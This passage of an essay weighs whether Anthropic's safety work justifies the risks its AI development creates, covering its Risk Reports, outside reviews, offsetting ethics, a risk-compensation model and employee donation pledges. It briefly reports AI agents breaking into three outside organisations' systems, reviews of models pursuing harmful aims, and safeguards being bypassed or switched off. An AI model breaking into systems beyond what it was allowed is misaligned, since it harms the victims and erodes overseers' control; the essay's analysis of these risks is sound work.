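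In late 2026 Anthropic tried slowing down. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and its staff used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. That autumn OpenAI was holding back one of its own models until it could meet its safety standards. Neither company stopped, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, so this doesn't show that competitors would follow a unilateral pause. To test the claim that they wouldn't, someone would have to track whether less careful developers gained customers, researchers or technical ground during those weeks, and whether they weakened their protections.

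## Can an AI developer's safety work justify the risks it creates?

A careful developer can argue not only that its competitors would be worse, but also that it removes danger by inventing protections that other companies copy, setting an example, and persuading governments to regulate. If these activities prevent more harm than its models cause, the developer reduces risk overall, like the chemical plant with the flood wall. Anthropic has made this claim in the most detail.

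### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models and its protections against them. In a short chapter near the end, the company considers whether it should keep building AI at all. It claims three benefits, counting only those it brings beyond the benefits of the AI industry as a whole.

- Anthropic can steer its models towards especially useful work. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and over 10,000 scientists used its research tools within 28 days.
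- It can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and pass them on. One example is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.
- It can inform governments and the public. It publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities, and it supported SB 53, a law on frontier AI that California passed.

Sharing safety practices helps only if competitors adopt them, but Anthropic thinks it can usefully inform people even if none do. It argues that both depend on having some of the world's most capable models, because researchers without such models could only theorise about making protections practical, and policymakers would have less reason to listen to a company that had fallen behind.

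Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that this work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, which means much of the benefit is still to come. The chapter includes figures on discounts and users, but no estimate of how much risk any of the activities removes. Anthropic added that it might have to rely more on the argument from benefits if the risks rose.

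The same report describes a side effect that is just as hard to measure. Competitors can train on the output of Anthropic's models, work out its methods, or attract investors because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. All of this speeds up the field. Anthropic said it wasn't obvious whether that raises or lowers the total risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But it might keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Because the size of the benefits is unknown and this side effect could be good or bad, nobody can calculate the net risk.

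Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August reached the same conclusion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it lists more benefits than the previous one, including the delayed release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and support for several state laws. He writes that it again does not estimate how much risk these benefits remove.

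Anthropic has estimated the risk of one danger, the design of a new biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave a 1% to 10% chance that any given well-resourced group attempts this, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used or escapes. With ten such groups, the combined chance of use or escape is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. thezvi thinks some of the estimates are too low.

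Holden Karnofsky made a more general version of the argument in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). He has since joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He compared AI development to a race across a minefield in which one player's mistake could hurt everyone. Rushing is dangerous, but a careful player who goes too slowly may let a careless one take the lead. A careful developer that stays ahead might reduce risk by using its systems to do safety research and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Karnofsky treated this as a difficult trade-off and didn't claim that careful developers should always race.

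### Who has checked the claim?

Outside reviewers have examined parts of both Risk Reports, mainly the parts about danger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of the February conclusions depended mostly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had asked them whether its model could replace junior researchers, because the model did too well on most standard tests for the results to be informative.

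*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's August assessment of the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

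Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review that section with access to internal messages and code. The review took 24 minutes and found the section honest overall, but found one passage more reassuring than the facts supported, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. This extra check is useful but not independent, because the model was one of the products being reviewed.

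The August report also shows that a developer's protections, like many carbon credits, can deliver less than their provider believes, so they need checking before anyone counts them as benefits. Anthropic uses filters to block conversations about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors who rated its models. About 50,000 contractors had access. The gap began in May 2025, so the filters had been off for about nine months when Anthropic gave its February verdict. Anthropic later found no clearly malicious use, but it raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

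Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this failure and several others. thezvi praises the report for that reason, but says the company obviously can't be objective about whether its own existence is good for the world. Both points are reasonable. A company can be honest about particular mistakes and still overestimate the total benefit of its work, because no single fact will disprove that estimate.

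The financial stakes have grown since October 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company reckless and accusing it of seeking power "in the name of the greater good". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories. Within a week there were more than 1,000, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

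A long list of signatures doesn't show that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. But one of the charges bears directly on Anthropic's argument. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the Center alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. If it did, some of the policy influence that Anthropic counts as a benefit should be counted as a harm.

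Outside reviewers may soon learn more, as Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators and METR expects its future reviews to be on different terms. But no outside organisation seems to have published an estimate of whether Anthropic's safety work prevents more harm than the company causes through its models and its influence on the AI race.

Arguments about Anthropic tend to be competing lists. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed signs that the company was racing, such as $500 billion in deals for computing power. Dario Amodei replied with a list of safety measures, including strict biological filters and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these measures cost Anthropic a lot. The expense is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but a measure can be expensive without removing much risk.

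### Which benefits count as offsets?

Anthropic's benefits fall into different categories, and the philosophical tests treat each one differently.

| Claimed benefit | Example | How far it helps to justify the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safer models of its own | Filters against biological weapons | Reduces the risk that needs justifying, but can't also offset what remains |
| Safer models at other companies | A competitor copies the filters | Earns no credit on Barry and Cullity's test, but could support a lesser-evil justification |
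| Unrelated good | Faster reports on an Ebola outbreak | Counts as a benefit of the activity, not as an offset |

Suppose a developer's new model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe without safety filters, but 0.3 points with them. The developer then has to justify the remaining 0.3 points, and it can't do so by citing the 0.7 points it avoided, just as a driver can't justify speeding by pointing out that his brakes work. On Barry and Cullity's Moralized Baseline, the developer gets no credit for precautions it already had a duty to take.

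Now suppose competitors copy the filters, which removes 0.5 points of risk from their models. Total risk then falls by 0.2 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same people are protected and endangered, so Stefánsson's main objection to carbon offsets has little force here. But the developer is forestalling risks that other companies would have created. That doesn't count on the Attributional Baseline, so the developer has still added 0.3 points. Berkey would sometimes allow forestalling, but only where the developer could instead have taken back the risk it added. It is hard to think of a way to do that for an AI model, as the extractor does for a motor boat.

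The developer may have a stronger case with a lesser-evil justification, which requires the harm to be necessary. Suppose the developer could have achieved 0.3 of the 0.5 points of protection using older, safer models. The new model is necessary for only the other 0.2 points, but it adds 0.3 points of risk. Total risk is lower than if the developer didn't exist, but higher than if it had used only the older models.

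Some safety work probably needs a frontier developer more than other work does. Anthropic has a good case that protections become cheap and reliable only when a company tries them on products that many people use. But some of the work can happen elsewhere. According to thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI models, was much better at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other methods. The institute needs access to powerful models but doesn't have to build them.

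Repairing software is harder to classify. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If criminals would have exploited some of these flaws with Claude's help, finding them first removes part of the risk that Anthropic created, much like replacing the plant's old tank. If criminals would have used other tools, Anthropic has prevented harm that somebody else would have caused. We can't tell from the number of flaws how many attacks of either kind this work prevented.

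The same report describes medical benefits. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it used to need up to a day. Like the plant's fertiliser, such benefits come from the dangerous activity itself. They matter, especially on Hansson's view that a risky practice should also benefit the people it endangers. But existing models already produce these benefits and will go on doing so without a more dangerous model, so the new model has to be justified by the additional good it will do.

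Anthropic has also committed stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi puts it at 5%. If that means 5% of the company, it was worth about $75 billion at the November valuation. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, that would save 15 to 25 million people from malaria, far more than die of it in a decade. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even this gift would not offset it. Whether gifts to some people can justify endangering others is a separate question.

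Some of the harm has already happened, and to particular victims. In 2026 AI agents run by Anthropic broke into the systems of three outside organisations, and the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a letter whether the company could confirm that there had been no other cases. On Byrne's view, lowering those organisations' other risks wouldn't cancel what Anthropic's agents did to them. They may have a claim to compensation however much useful safety research the company has published.

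### How large should the margin be?

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI teams preparing to control future AI systems. After resigning, he proposed that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". A developer would have to account for harms to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and submit its case to independent reviewers.

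Saunders also wants the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not be enough, but 10 to 1 might be, if the developer was confident that its calculations weren't wrong by a factor of ten. He uses the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as a model. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations convinced them it wouldn't. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. He doubts that anyone can calculate the risks of AI that well.

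Anthropic's February report meets part of this standard, because it includes the harm from speeding up other developers. But it is not rigorous enough. It reaches these wider questions only after more than 80 pages, covers the benefits in only about four, and gives no ratio of benefits to harms.

One objection to a tenfold margin is that it would forbid some actions that make everyone safer. Suppose a developer adds 0.2 points of risk and prevents 1 point. The ratio is five to one, so the margin would require the developer to stop. If its figures are right, stopping leaves the world with 0.8 points more risk. Saunders could answer that he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because some disasters are irreversible, but a disaster caused by another developer would be irreversible too.

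He has a better answer, which is that the errors are likely to be large. Suppose the developer meets his standard by estimating that it adds 0.1 points of risk and prevents 1 point. If it really adds three times as much and prevents a quarter as much, it adds 0.3 points and prevents 0.25. Two fairly ordinary mistakes can therefore wipe out a tenfold margin. Swinfield and colleagues found that estimates for forest carbon projects were wrong by a factor of about ten, even though forests are easier to measure than AI risk because satellites can count trees.

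Saunders's margin protects against errors in the estimates. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one needs a further margin. If a death caused counts ten times as much as a death prevented, and the estimates could also be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer would have to show that it prevents a hundred times as much harm as it causes. Someone who rejects the doctrine of doing and allowing, or who has much better estimates than anyone has now, could defend a smaller margin.

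Saunders would also expect a company in a race to write down in advance when it would stop racing, keep checking how close its competitors are, and seriously try to negotiate. These conditions are easier to verify than a net benefit.

### A rule against racing

Other critics object to weighing the risks against the benefits at all. They hold that building something with a substantial chance of killing everyone is wrong in the way murder is, and that other people building it is no excuse. In their analogy, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself with a method that is slightly less likely to work.

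A defender of careful developers can answer that the comparison is unfair, because Anthropic isn't trying to kill anyone. A closer comparison might be a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. She introduces a new risk but reduces the patient's overall chance of dying. The critics reply that surgeons need consent. It would be wrong to operate on an unwilling stranger even if the operation improved his chances, and no developer has the consent of everyone its systems could kill.

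Defenders can point to cases in which governments act without everyone's consent. Many people think a country with nuclear weapons should seek mutual disarmament but needn't disarm alone, even though keeping its weapons risks starting a catastrophic war by accident. So a rule against contributing to such dangers may have exceptions. But this argument supports companies less than governments, which have at least some authority to decide on behalf of their citizens.

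The better argument for a strict rule is that people can't be trusted to judge when they are the exception. Every developer has reasons to believe it is the careful one. If five companies each enter the race because they think they are safer than the other four, at least four of them are mistaken, and all five add to the danger. A rule against racing would stop all five if they followed it. The drawback is that, if the others ignored the rule, it would still stop a company that followed it and really was much safer.

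The critics allow some exceptions. A company might be justified in building a dangerous system if it announced that its whole industry should be shut down, lobbied hard for this, and carried on only because society had refused. This would be something like asking for consent. Anthropic does warn about the dangers and call for regulation, but Amodei has said that halting AI development would be undesirable, so the company doesn't meet this condition. A company that studied and publicised the dangers without ever releasing a frontier model might also be an exception.

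The disagreement is therefore partly about how good a reason must be to override the rule, as it is among threshold deontologists, and partly about who decides whether a reason meets that standard. Critics think a developer's own estimate that it reduces risk should not be enough, even if the estimate is correct.

### When safety work leads to more risk

Safety work can make a developer willing to create more danger, an effect economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which largely cancelled the improvement. Several later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence is stronger that racing drivers take more risks when their cars become safer.

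A simple model shows how this could happen with AI. A laboratory sees how much safety work, *S*, has been done, and then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls as *C* increases and rises as *S* increases. The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *k* + *C*, where *k* is the value of life without the new system. It therefore chooses the *C* that maximises expected value, (*k* + *C*) × e^(−C/S).

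Each small increase in capability raises the value of surviving by a proportion of 1/(*k* + *C*) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion of 1/*S*. The laboratory stops when these are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it deploys nothing. The table uses *k* = 10, and its last column shows what happens if technology or regulation caps capability at 10.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival with capability capped at 10 |
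|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 90% |

If the laboratory kept capability at 10, doubling its safety work from 20 to 40 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. But it also triples capability, so the chance falls to 47%. The laboratory does this because the expected result improves from 12.1 to 18.9 by its own values, not because of carelessness or moral licensing.

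Someone who gets only a fifth of the benefit from greater capability but faces the same chance of dying may see it differently. Suppose her life is worth 10 without the system. With safety work at 20, her expected value is (10 + 2) × 0.61, or about 7.3, and doubling the safety work raises it to only 7.6. She would be better off if the safety work had never made the system seem worth deploying.

The result depends on *k*. If the laboratory thinks life without its system would be as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is 0 and the chance of survival is 37% regardless of how much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without the system would be worse than a catastrophe, *k* is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. But most people value their lives as they are, which makes *k* positive, and safety work then lowers the chance of survival.

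The effect also depends on how much the laboratory is holding back. Hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first models, so there would be few deaths in the air. Making planes safe enough to use must at first have led to more deaths, and later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Airlines today have little to gain from flying more recklessly, so they are unlikely to cancel out much of the improvement by taking more risks. The last column of the table follows the same pattern.

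If AI developers already release almost everything they can build, safety work should mostly reduce risk. If they are holding back more capable systems because of the danger, safety work may lead them to release those systems. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 suggest that safety concerns have begun to restrain developers, so this problem may become more serious. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect in AI.

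Safety tests that reveal a laboratory's overconfidence are less likely to backfire than some other safety work. Suppose the true level of safety work is 20, but the laboratory believes it is 40. It deploys a system with a capability of 30, and the chance of survival is 22%. Tests that exposed the mistake would lead it to choose a capability of 10 instead, raising the chance to 61%. This favours Anthropic's claim to do good by informing people about risks. Its claim to do good by making powerful models safe enough to sell is weaker, because Anthropic must also count the danger of any model it wouldn't otherwise have released.

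### Can employees offset their work?

In a 2026 online debate about pledges for AI laboratory employees, one suggestion was that they could make up for advancing AI by giving part of their pay to safety causes. Participants disagreed widely about how much employees would need to give.

One guess is that the average employee of an AI developer would have to donate about 100% of their salary to offset the harm of their work, though the amount would vary widely between jobs. On this estimate, a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of progress in AI capabilities does harm, but money is a poor way to buy safety. Another estimate is that spending on capabilities was about 1,000 times spending on safety, and that the ratio could fall to 10 to 1 if every employee pledged 10% of their salary.

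That second figure seems too optimistic. It would be about right if salaries made up nearly all the spending on capabilities, but much of the money goes on computing power. Suppose salaries are a tenth of that spending. For every $1,000 spent on capabilities, employees earn $100 and give away $10. Together with the existing $1, that makes $11 for safety, a ratio of about 91 to 1. The ratio also doesn't measure how much risk either kind of spending adds or removes.

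One objection to offsetting a risky job with donations is that the donations often fund the same strategy as the job. Someone might join an AI laboratory because she thinks careful companies should build advanced AI first, then donate to groups that share this view. If the strategy is mistaken, her job does harm and her donations do no good. A better offset would still work if her job turned out to be harmful.

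Suppose she thinks the strategy has a 50% chance of being right. The table shows how many units of risk she adds or removes in each case.

| | If the strategy is right | If the strategy is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job | −4 | +10 | +3 |
| Gift to groups with the same strategy | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Gift to groups that guard against its failure | 0 | −6 | −3 |

Either gift brings the average risk she adds to zero, but if the strategy is wrong, she adds 10 units of risk with the first gift and only 4 with the second. The second is clearly better for someone worried that her laboratory is making a terrible mistake, and it might go to people campaigning for limits on the laboratory. Anthropic's own safety research has the same weakness as the first gift, to the extent that it works only if the company's general approach to AI is right.

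Some participants rejected offsetting altogether. They said that no payment could make up for helping to end the world, or that thinking in prices weakens people's sense of obligation. Others pointed out that "safety causes" is a vague term, and that some work under that name may speed up AI development.

Another worry was that an employee who gives to causes she cares about has a new reason to keep her job and do what the company asks, because leaving would cost those causes money. One participant therefore proposed that employees commit to giving nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a randomly chosen charity that does little good. The money would offset nothing, but employees would find it easier to object or resign.
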